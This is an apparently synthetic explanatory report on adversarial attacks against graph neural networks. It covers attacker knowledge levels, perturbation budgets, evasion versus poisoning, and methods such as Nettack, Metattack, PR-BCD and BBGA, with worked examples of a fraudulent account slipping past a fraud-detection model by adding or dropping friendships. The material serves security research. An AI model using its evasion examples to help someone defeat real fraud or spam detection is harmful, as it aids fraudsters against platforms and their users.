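# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: what attackers are assumed to know, what they may change, and how realistic this is

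## What is an attack on a graph neural network, and how does it differ from an attack on images or text?

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Social networks, citation records and maps of interacting genes all have this form. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a representation of each node from the node's own data and its neighbours' data. These representations are often used to classify the nodes. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a deliberate change to the graph, usually a small one, that causes the model to give a wrong answer.

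Adversarial attacks first drew attention in image recognition, where slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a good classifier fail. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann extended the idea to graphs in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which they described as the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry attributes. They were concerned because people use graph models on the web, where spammers feed false information into social networks and fraudsters manipulate reviews. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), Jin, Li and colleagues add credit scoring, where a fraudster can fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past the fraud detection model.

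### The model under attack

Suppose the operator of a social network wants to find fraudulent accounts. Two tables describe the network. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per account, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if accounts $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per account and one column per attribute, such as the age of the account or the share of its posts that advertise something. The operator's staff have investigated some accounts and labelled them fraudulent or ordinary. Node classification is the task of predicting the labels of the rest.

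An ordinary classifier would read one row of $X$ at a time and ignore $A$. A GNN uses both, on the expectation that linked accounts tend to be alike, a tendency known as homophily. The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

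Here $H^{(l)}$ is the table of node representations that enters layer $l$, with $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that each node keeps its own data when it takes in its neighbours' data. The matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degree $d_i$ of each node $i$, which is its number of links, including the self-link. Multiplying $H^{(l)}$ by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, which Kipf and Welling abbreviate to $\hat{A}$, replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Node $j$ enters node $i$'s sum with weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same for every node, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

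Two such layers make up the model that Zügner and colleagues attacked:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the model's probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. With two layers, each prediction uses information from every account up to two links away. Training picks the weights that minimise $-\sum_v \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where the sum runs over the labelled nodes and $c_v$ is the label of node $v$. This quantity is small when the model gives high probability to the labels the staff assigned.

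Training changes $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ but not $\hat{A}$. The friendships are input and also determine whose data flows to whom, and the formula has no check for whether a friendship is genuine. Someone who can add friendships can therefore redirect part of the computation without access to the operator's machines.

### One added edge

A small example shows how little change this can require. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) uses a simpler version of the GCN in which each layer takes a plain average, giving every neighbour the weight $1/d_i$. Suppose a trained model has one such layer and one feature, the share of an account's posts that advertise a shop. The model classes an account as fraudulent when the average of this feature over the account and its neighbours exceeds 0.5.

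A fraudulent account has the value 0.9, and its two friends have 0.6 and 0.3. The average is

$$(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.60,$$

and the model correctly flags the account. Its owner now befriends an ordinary user whose value is 0.1:

$$(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.475.$$

The account passes as ordinary. It advertises exactly as much as before, and no row of $X$ has changed.

A node's classification margin measures how close the node is to such a flip. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If we use the average as the score for "fraudulent" and one minus the average as the score for "ordinary", the added edge lowered the margin from 0.20 to −0.05.

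A new friend changes the average less when an account already has many friends. If the fraudster had nineteen friends instead of two, and the average over all twenty accounts were again 0.60, one new friend with the value 0.1 would lower it only to 12.1/21, or about 0.58. The fraudster would need six such friends to bring the average below the threshold. In the full GCN, the choice of friend also matters, because a friend's weight depends on the degrees of both accounts. For an account of degree 4, a new friend of degree 4 has weight 1/4 in the sum, while a celebrity of degree 100 has weight 1/20.

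The new edge also affects the ordinary user at its other end. If that user already had three friends with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, connecting to the fraudster raises the user's average from 0.15 to 0.30. The model still classes the user correctly, but by a smaller margin.

### The terms that describe an attack

Most of the vocabulary of the field fits into one formula. In the version of Jin and colleagues, lightly rewritten, the attacker looks for a changed graph $G' = (A', X')$ that solves

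$$\min_{G'} \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')_u,\, y_u\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(G_{\text{train}})\right).$$

The function $f$ is the victim model, which the attacker wants to mislead, and $\theta^*$ is its trained weights. $V_t$ is the set of nodes the attacker wants misclassified, $y_u$ is the class of node $u$, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that falls as the model's predictions get worse. This loss is often the training loss with the sign reversed.

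In an evasion attack, $G_{\text{train}}$ is the original graph, and the fraudster adds friends after the operator has trained the model. In a poisoning attack, $G_{\text{train}}$ is the changed graph $G'$, so the new friendships are already in the data when the operator trains. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change also alters $\theta^*$, so the attacker has to account for how the model will train on the changed graph.

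The set $V_t$ distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at one node or a few, from untargeted attacks, which aim to lower accuracy across all the test nodes. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks and influencer attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker alters the target node itself, as the fraudster above did by befriending someone. In an influencer attack, the attacker alters only other nodes and relies on the model to pass the effect on to the target.

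An attacker may change a graph's edges, its node features or its set of nodes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) sorts attacks by which of the model's two inputs they perturb, the adjacency matrix $A$ or the feature matrix $X$, and notes that both kinds have evasion and poisoning variants. Node injection changes both inputs, because each new node brings its own row of features and its own links. The existing nodes keep their features and the links among them.

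Some limit has to apply, or the attacker could replace the graph outright. The usual one is a perturbation budget $\Delta$, which Zügner and colleagues write as

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

When features are also 0 or 1, this is the number of altered features plus the number of added or deleted edges. Injection needs a different kind of count. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have, and keeps the new features between the smallest and largest values already in the data.

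All these budgets count changes without considering how hard each one would be for a real person to make. A link between two strangers' accounts counts the same as a link from the attacker's own account. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of the whole field, warns that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that real adversaries may not have.

### What the attacker knows

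Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the graph, the features and the labels. A grey-box attacker doesn't know the parameters but has other information, such as the training labels, and can use it to train a surrogate model. The attacker then attacks the surrogate, hoping that the same attack will work on the victim model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but sees $A$ and $X$ and may query the model for its outputs. Six years later, Ngo and colleagues distinguish grey-box from black-box attackers in the same way.

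Many others do not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, describe a grey-box attacker as one who might know only the model's architecture, and they grade knowledge of the data on a scale of its own, from perfect to minimal. They also record the term "no-box" for an attack on a surrogate. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a standard test bed for attacks and defences, let their black-box attacker use the training labels. Here is what the same word covers in five papers:

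| Work | Training labels | Answers from the victim model |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | no | yes |
| Chen and colleagues (the survey) | a separate question | a limited number at most |
| Zheng and colleagues | yes | a limited number |
| Chen and colleagues (on injection) | yes, to train a surrogate | no |
| Ma and colleagues | no | no |

Different papers can therefore put the same attack in different categories. Jin and colleagues classify Metattack, a poisoning method that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, as grey-box, while Zheng and colleagues classify it as black-box. *TDGIA* (2021) describes the setting of its injection attack as "black-box and evasion". Usage has not settled since. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) calls gradient attacks on a surrogate "transfer-based black-box".

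It is debatable whether an attacker would have the labels. On the social network, they record which accounts the staff investigated and what they found, and an outsider is much more likely to see who is friends with whom. An attacker who has the labels can train a fair imitation of the victim model, whereas one without them has only the graph and, at best, the model's answers. From here on, this report uses "grey-box" and "black-box" as defined by Jin and colleagues, whose definitions distinguish these two situations.

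### Pixels, words and edges

An image is a grid of numbers, in the common 8-bit format whole numbers from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method, a classic attack on image classifiers, changes an image $x$ with label $y$ to

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the model's loss, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, which is written $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 4$, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the original paper on the method, describes this limit as a "max norm box" around the image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains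 that this bound is chosen because it encourages the altered image to look like the original. So $\epsilon$ limits what the attacker can change and also serves as a substitute for checking that a person would still see the same picture.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences and produces new ones from it over many generations, while a language model removes substitute words that do not fit their context. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) treats the task as a search over combinations of substitutions; in one set of its comparisons, the searches replaced between 7% and 15% of the words. In its human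 evaluation, three workers read each altered text, labelled its sentiment, and rated on a three-point scale whether a human or a machine had written it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) applies similar criteria, including naturalness, grammar and preserved sentiment, to substitutions made by people and by four algorithms.

Edges are discrete, as words are, so discreteness alone does not set graphs apart from text. An account either has a given friend or does not, and an attacker cannot make a change less conspicuous by making only part of it. Zügner and colleagues give this as a reason why the gradient methods used to attack images do not carry over directly to graphs, although most graph attacks still use gradients.

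The number of possible edits is large even on a small graph. Cora, a network of machine-learning papers on which researchers test most of these methods, has 2,708 nodes, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 features per paper. Any two papers form a pair whose link the attacker could flip, from absent to present or the reverse, which gives

$$\frac{2{,}708 \times 2{,}707}{2} = 3{,}665{,}278$$

possible edge flips. Only about 0.15% of those pairs have a link, so nearly every available flip is an addition. An attacker with a budget of two flips has some 6.7 trillion combinations to choose from, and with five flips about $5.5 \times 10^{30}$. A direct attack on one paper is far more tractable, since only 2,707 flips touch that paper and a computer could try them all. The totals grow with the square of the number of nodes: Pubmed, another citation network, has about seven times as many nodes as Cora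 and 53 times as many pairs.

A sharper difference is that nodes depend on one another. Altering one photograph after training doesn't change an image classifier's answer for any other photograph, but altering one node can change a graph model's answers for other nodes. In the earlier example, the fraudster has the value 0.9 and friends at 0.6 and 0.3. If the fraudster hijacks the friend's account at 0.6 and deletes enough advertisements to bring it down to 0.2, the fraudster's average falls to 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and the model clears the fraudster's account even though nobody has changed it. This is an influencer attack, and with a two-layer model the hijacked account could be a friend of a friend. Before their experiments, Zügner and colleagues noted that this dependence might make predictions sturdier, because they rest on many nodes, or more fragile, because a single manipulated node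 could mislead many others. Their experiments pointed to vulnerability, with accuracy dropping sharply after few changes.

An image classifier is trained without the images it will later classify, but a graph neural network can be trained on a graph that includes the nodes it will later classify. Kipf and Welling trained on Cora with 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, but gave the model the features and citations of all 2,708 papers, including those whose labels it was to predict. This is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the model receives its test nodes only after training.

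Zügner and colleagues concluded from this that evasion attacks, which keep the model fixed, are unrealistic for transductive graph learning, because altering test nodes that are in the training data also alters the training data. A fair test, in their view, retrains the model after the attack. Zheng and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view. They argue that an operator who still has the clean graph will train on it, so the poisoning will have no effect. An operator who no longer has it can't compare the poisoned graph with the original, so it makes little sense to require that the two look similar. They also criticised the 2020 KDD Cup, an attack-and-defence contest, because its test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the injected ones. Their benchmark therefore allows only evasion attacks in the inductive setting.

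Chen and colleagues take the same position in their work on injection. To support it, they trained an ordinary two-layer GCN on Cora after replacing labels with random ones. Training accuracy was close to 100% even when every label was random, so an operator could not tell from that figure that the data had gone bad.

The disagreement seems to reflect a difference between platforms more than an error on either side. An operator who retrains every week on the whole network is vulnerable to poisoning, while one who trains on vetted accounts and then scores newcomers with a fixed model is vulnerable to evasion. Ngo and colleagues measure both. They attack a node, record the prediction of the model trained on clean data, then retrain on the altered graph and record the new prediction.

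Above all, graphs lack the human judge that images and text have. Anyone can see that a noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a fluent reader can tell whether an altered film review is still positive, without seeing the original in either case. But nobody can look at a graph of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citations and pick out the citation that does not belong, and Zügner and colleagues observe that large graphs are unsuited to visual inspection. Statistical checks can replace visual inspection, but Zheng and colleagues object that the ones attackers had proposed, such as comparing degree distributions, all require the clean graph for reference. A limit of four grey levels per pixel is based on what people can see, whereas a budget of five edges is only a count and does not establish whether the true label survives the changes.

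## Why do most attacks assume access to the model's gradients?

An attacker could find the most damaging edge change on Cora by testing each of the 3.7 million possible flips separately, running the model each time to measure the loss. Experiments often allow changes to 5% of the edges, which on Cora means 271 flips. Choosing them one at a time this way would take about a billion runs of the model, compared with 271 using gradients. In a poisoning attack, each run would be a full training run.

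The saving comes from the way neural networks learn. After a run, the software can work back through the computation and obtain the derivative of the loss with respect to every number that went into it. This backward pass costs about as much as a few ordinary runs, however many derivatives it produces. Training uses the derivatives for the weights, whereas an attacker uses the ones for the adjacency matrix. The GCN formula accepts any number as an entry of $A$, not only 0 or 1, so the derivative exists, and the attacker can estimate the effect of flipping the pair $(i,j)$ as

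$$\mathcal{L}(A \text{ with } (i,j) \text{ flipped}) - \mathcal{L}(A) \approx (1 - 2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

The factor $1 - 2A_{ij}$ is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, because adding an edge raises $A_{ij}$ from 0 to 1 and deleting one lowers it from 1 to 0.

These derivatives depend on the model's weights, so the attacker needs the victim's weights or a substitute. Most published attacks assume the attacker has one or the other.

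### Nettack: a simplified model and a greedy search

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to make a model misclassify one chosen node. An exact solution would require working out how the victim model would retrain after every candidate change. They avoided this by training a surrogate model once on the clean graph and choosing all the changes against that fixed surrogate. They then trained the victim on the altered graph.

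Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. Once the ReLU is gone, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The softmax does not affect the difference between two classes' log-probabilities, so the attacker can drop it as well and maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

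$\mathcal{L}_s$ is the surrogate's score for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its score for the node's original class $c_{\text{old}}$. When it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the node. At each step, Nettack computes the $\mathcal{L}_s$ that would result from each permitted edge flip or feature change, then makes the change that gives the highest value. It repeats this until it has used up the budget. The search is greedy, so it does not look ahead to combinations of changes.

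This is affordable because of the simplification. When only edges change, $XW$ stays constant and the attacker needs just one row of $\hat{A}^2$. For two different nodes $u$ and $v$, an entry of that matrix is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\left(\frac{A_{uv}}{d_u} + \frac{A_{uv}}{d_v} + \sum_k \frac{A_{uk}A_{kv}}{d_k}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours that $u$ and $v$ share. Flipping the edge $(m,n)$ changes the degrees of $m$ and $n$ and the few terms that contain them. Everything else stays as it was, so Nettack can update each entry in constant time instead of multiplying the matrices again.

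Nettack therefore scores edges exactly, at least on its surrogate. It uses gradients only for features, and these also give the exact effect because the surrogate is linear in the features. Ngo and colleagues still describe it as gradient-based. Like the gradient methods, it needs a complete set of trained weights. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, about three changes were typically enough to make the surrogate misclassify a target.

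### Metattack: differentiating through training

A poisoned edge does damage partly by changing what the model learns, and a surrogate with fixed weights doesn't capture this change. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) accounted for it by differentiating through the training process. Their method, Metattack, aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

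Suppose the surrogate trains for $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(A)).$$

Every step uses $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ are themselves a function of $A$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the attacker's loss is

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(A)).$$

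The term $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}/\partial A$ captures an edge's effect on the predictions of a trained model, and the product after it captures the edge's effect on the weights. Computing the product requires backpropagating through all the training steps, and the experiments used 100.

The attacker wants to spoil the predictions for unlabelled nodes but does not know their labels, so Zügner and Günnemann tried maximising two substitutes for the loss on those nodes. The first is the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that fits its training data badly will probably do badly on other nodes too. The second uses the surrogate's predictions as the missing labels and computes the loss on the unlabelled nodes from them, which worked better on average. Metattack then multiplies the meta-gradient for each pair of nodes by $1 - 2A_{uv}$, adds or removes the edge between the pair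 with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats.

When Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified 24.5% of the unlabelled nodes, compared with 16.6% on the clean graph. When Zügner and Günnemann left the changes' effect on the trained weights out of the gradient, the error was only 17.2%. They also tested a rule that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. About 71% of Metattack's changes were also additions between classes, and the rule had all the true labels, but it raised the error to only 18.0%. The damage evidently depends on which pairs of nodes the attacker connects, and the meta-gradient supplies that information.

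Another experiment by Zügner and Günnemann shows that Metattack does most of its damage through training. After it had altered 25% of the edges, a model trained on the clean graph still classified 83% of nodes correctly on the corrupted one, down from 85%. A model trained on the corrupted graph got only about half right, even when tested on the clean graph. Metattack's edits would therefore do little harm to an operator who had already trained the model.

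The method needs a derivative for each of the $N^2$ entries of the matrix and a record of the weights at every training step, which limits it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. A version that adds up the ordinary gradients during training doesn't need this record, and it reached 21.8% on the same test. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the meta-gradient to models that predict links.

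### Projected gradient descent: fractional edges

Nettack and Metattack commit to one flip at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead optimised all the flips together. They gave every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, equal to 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise, so that the altered graph is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}.$$

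They then relax the problem by letting each $s_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1. With $s_{ij} = 0.3$, an absent edge becomes an edge of weight 0.3, and a present edge drops to weight 0.7. The real graph has no fractional edges, but allowing them makes the loss change smoothly with the variables, so the attacker can lower it by ordinary gradient descent.

Each iteration takes a gradient descent step on the attack loss $f$, giving $a = s - \eta\nabla f(s)$ for a step size $\eta$. Some values of $a$ may then lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget $\Delta$. A projection moves $a$ to the nearest permitted point by subtracting the same number $\mu$ from every value and then clipping each to the range from 0 to 1. If clipping alone satisfies the budget, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the $\mu$ that makes the clipped values sum to $\Delta$.

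For example, suppose there are four pairs, a budget of one flip, and the values $(1.1,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ -0.2)$ after a gradient step. Clipping alone gives $(1,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0)$, which sums to 2. Subtracting $\mu = 0.4$ from each value before clipping gives $(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$, which sums to 1.

The attacker must then convert the fractional edges into edges that are either present or absent. Xu and colleagues treated each $s_{ij}$ as the probability of a flip, drew 20 random sets of flips, and kept the most damaging set that stayed within the budget. In the example, a single draw flips only the first pair with probability 0.49, only the second with probability 0.09, neither with probability 0.21, and both, which exceeds the budget, with probability 0.21.

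Against a GCN with fixed weights on Cora, this attack raised the misclassification rate from 18.2% to 28.0% by changing 5% of the edges. A greedy gradient attack on the same model reached 25.2%, so optimising the flips jointly helped somewhat. For victim models that retrain, Xu and colleagues alternated between steps that improve the weights and steps that change the graph to harm the model. Their results were close to Metattack's, slightly ahead on Cora and no better on Citeseer, another citation network. They warned that this last comparison is not quite fair, since the retrained weights could be poor for reasons unrelated to the attack.

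### PR-BCD: optimising a random part of the graph

Storing one variable per pair takes too much memory for a large graph. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes and 194 million pairs, and Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues estimate in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) that attacking its full matrix takes around 20 GB. They observed that the solution contains at most $\Delta$ flips, so nearly all the variables end at zero and the attacker doesn't need to store them.

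Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), draws a random block of $b$ pairs, with $b$ larger than the budget, and sets their flip probabilities to zero. It computes the gradient for those pairs alone, takes a step, and projects the probabilities back onto the budget much as Xu and colleagues do. Many of the probabilities are then zero, and PR-BCD replaces those pairs with new random ones and keeps the rest. If more than half of the pairs in the block have positive probabilities, it discards those with the lowest probabilities until half of the places are free. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs, refines the probabilities of the ones it has, and samples real flips from them. Beyond what the model itself needs, memory use grows with $b$ rather than with the square of the number of nodes.

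Most pairs never enter a block. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), PR-BCD ran on a citation network of 169,000 papers with blocks of one million pairs, for 200 rounds and then 50 more with the block fixed. That network has about 14 billion pairs, so at most 1.4% of them can have entered a block. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack needn't test every edge. On small graphs, their method did about as well as the version that optimizes all the variables, over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs. They attacked whole graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes and single nodes in a graph of 111 million. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines the same block scheme with differentiation through training to poison graphs too large for Metattack.

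### When the gradient picks the wrong edge

A gradient describes what happens when an edge's weight changes slightly, but the attacker has to change it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The averaging model from the previous section shows how the gradient can therefore mislead an attacker. The model flags an account as fraudulent when the average over the account and its friends exceeds 0.5. Suppose a fraudulent account has the value 0.9 and two friends with values 0.85 and 0.05, which gives an average of 0.60. Its owner can make one change, and could befriend a user with value 0.25 or drop the friend with value 0.85.

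If the new friendship has weight $w$, the average is $(1.8 + 0.25w)/(3 + w)$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is $(0.25 - 0.60)/3 = -0.117$. Removing the friend at 0.85 would lower that friend's weight from 1 to 0, and the same calculation gives a predicted drop of 0.083.

| Change | Average predicted from the gradient | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Befriend the user at 0.25 | 0.483 | 0.513 |
| Drop the friend at 0.85 | 0.517 | 0.475 |

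The gradient ranks the new friendship, which leaves the account flagged, above the deletion that would have cleared it. This error arises because an edge's weight also appears in the denominator of the average, so the average changes nonlinearly with the weight, and the gradient gives only a linear approximation. With three accounts in the average, the gradient overstates the effect of every addition by a third and understates that of every deletion by a third. These errors shrink as the number of friends grows.

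On real models the error can be worse. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found cases where even the signs disagreed. They said this was why Nettack did better than a gradient attack adapted from images. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) also reports many pairs of edge flips that lower the loss separately but raise it together. Conversely, in a two-layer model, a new link between two accounts far from the target has no effect on the target, and so has zero gradient, until the target befriends one of them. Jin and colleagues report one remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between an edge's absence and its presence. For a single edge, the average over the whole path equals the true change, but the method takes extra passes through the model.

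The attacker's choice of loss can also misdirect the attack. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers usually maximise the cross-entropy, which for a node is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the true class. Its slope with respect to the true class's score is $-(1-p)$. A node that the model already gets wrong, with $p = 0.05$, has a slope of −0.95, while a correctly classified node near the boundary, with $p = 0.55$, has a slope of −0.45. The gradient is therefore larger for the misclassified node, where the attacker has nothing left to gain. Geisler and colleagues often saw the loss rise on large graphs while accuracy did not change. They replaced the cross-entropy with $\tanh(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*})$, where $z$ are the scores before the softmax and $c^*$ is the true class. This function flattens out for nodes far from the boundary on either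 side, and losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

So a failed gradient attack does not show that a model is robust. Akhondzadeh and colleagues searched for flips using a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, and report an additional accuracy drop of about 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack.

### Surrogates, and when attacks transfer

Xu et al. and Geisler et al. give the attacker the victim model's weights. Nettack and Metattack, which both count as grey-box attacks, do not. Zügner and Günnemann state that their attacks "do not assume any knowledge about or access to the target classifiers". This is true of the weights, outputs and architecture, but the attacker has the victim's training labels and complete access to a surrogate model trained on them. Grey-box attacks of this kind are therefore white-box attacks on the surrogate.

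Attacks designed on a surrogate work only if they transfer, meaning that the changes chosen against the surrogate also mislead the victim. Zügner and colleagues tested this on the GCN, on Column Networks (CLN), which also pass information between neighbours, and on DeepWalk, which learns from random walks on the graph and ignores features. The attacker could make up to the target's degree plus two changes. The table gives the share of target nodes that each model classified correctly before the attack and after training on the altered graph. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

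| Network | GCN | CLN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% → 1% | 84% → 17% | 82% → 2% |
| Citeseer | 88% → 2% | 76% → 20% | 71% → 1% |
| PolBlogs | 93% → 6% | 92% → 47% | 63% → 6% |

These are direct attacks. They probably transfer this well because the models all draw on a node's surroundings, which can mislead any of them when the node has more false neighbours than true ones. When the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbours, the GCN on Cora-ML still classified 67% of the targets correctly.

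Transferred attacks can also work when the attacker sees only part of the graph. In a direct attack, Nettack did substantial harm when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, though attacks through neighbours needed about 75%. The evidence for Metattack is weaker. Zügner and Günnemann tested it with a subgraph containing 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10% of the edges, and report that misclassification rose consistently. On Cora-ML, the GCN's misclassification rate rose from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, it rose from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error.

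Attacks computed on a surrogate model succeed much less often when the victim model screens its edges. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD on a fixed surrogate, changing one edge per target on Cora. The attack misled an ordinary GCN on 32% of the targets, but misled GNNGuard, a model with a built-in defence, on only 8%.

Even without access to the classifier, an attacker can benefit greatly from knowing which labelled nodes it is trained on. Zügner and Günnemann trained every victim model on the same labelled nodes that the attacker had used. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack's changes to Cora were concentrated around those nodes. With a budget of 20% of all edges, the changes among the labelled nodes outnumbered the edges originally there. When Zhan and Pei trained the GCN on the labelled validation nodes instead, using the same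 poisoned graph, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.5%. The remaining error of 19.5% is lower than the 21.3% they measured elsewhere in the paper after adding the same number of edges at random.

### BBGA: gradients without labels

Zhan and Pei concluded that an attack should not depend on any particular set of labels, so they built the Black-Box Gradient Attack (BBGA), which uses none. It uses the graph and the node features, but not the victim model's weights or outputs. It first groups the nodes with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, and treats each node's group as its label. A surrogate model trained on these pseudo-labels then makes predictions for all the nodes.

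Since the attacker does not know which nodes the operator has labelled, BBGA looks for changes that would do harm whichever they are. It divides the nodes into five parts. For each part $i$ it trains a surrogate on that part alone, computes Metattack's meta-gradient for the loss on all the other nodes, and gives every pair a score $S^i(u,v)$. It combines the five scores as

$$S(u,v) = \begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S^i(u,v) & \text{if } \sigma_{uv} < \tilde{\sigma},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

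where $\sigma_{uv}$ is the standard deviation of the pair's five scores and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the median of these deviations over all pairs. Half of the pairs therefore drop out because their effect depends too much on which part did the training. BBGA flips the best remaining pair and repeats. A further rule forbids links between nodes whose features have almost nothing in common, since some defences delete such links.

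BBGA shows that an attacker can obtain usable gradients without any true labels, but it is less clear how much these gradients help the attack. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rates when the attacker changes 20% or 40% of the edges.

| Network | Random additions, 20% | BBGA, 20% | Random additions, 40% | BBGA, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 21.3% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Citeseer | 27.3% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 32.2% |
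| Cora-ML | 24.8% | 30.3% | 30.8% | 45.1% |

On Cora and Citeseer, BBGA gains two or three percentage points over adding edges blindly, at budgets few real attackers could expect to have. Its advantage is large only on Cora-ML. With the victim's true labels, Metattack reached a misclassification rate of 44% on Cora at the 20% budget, compared with 24% for BBGA. The two experiments placed different restrictions on edges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the strength of grey-box attacks comes from the labels.

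### A worst case or a likely attacker

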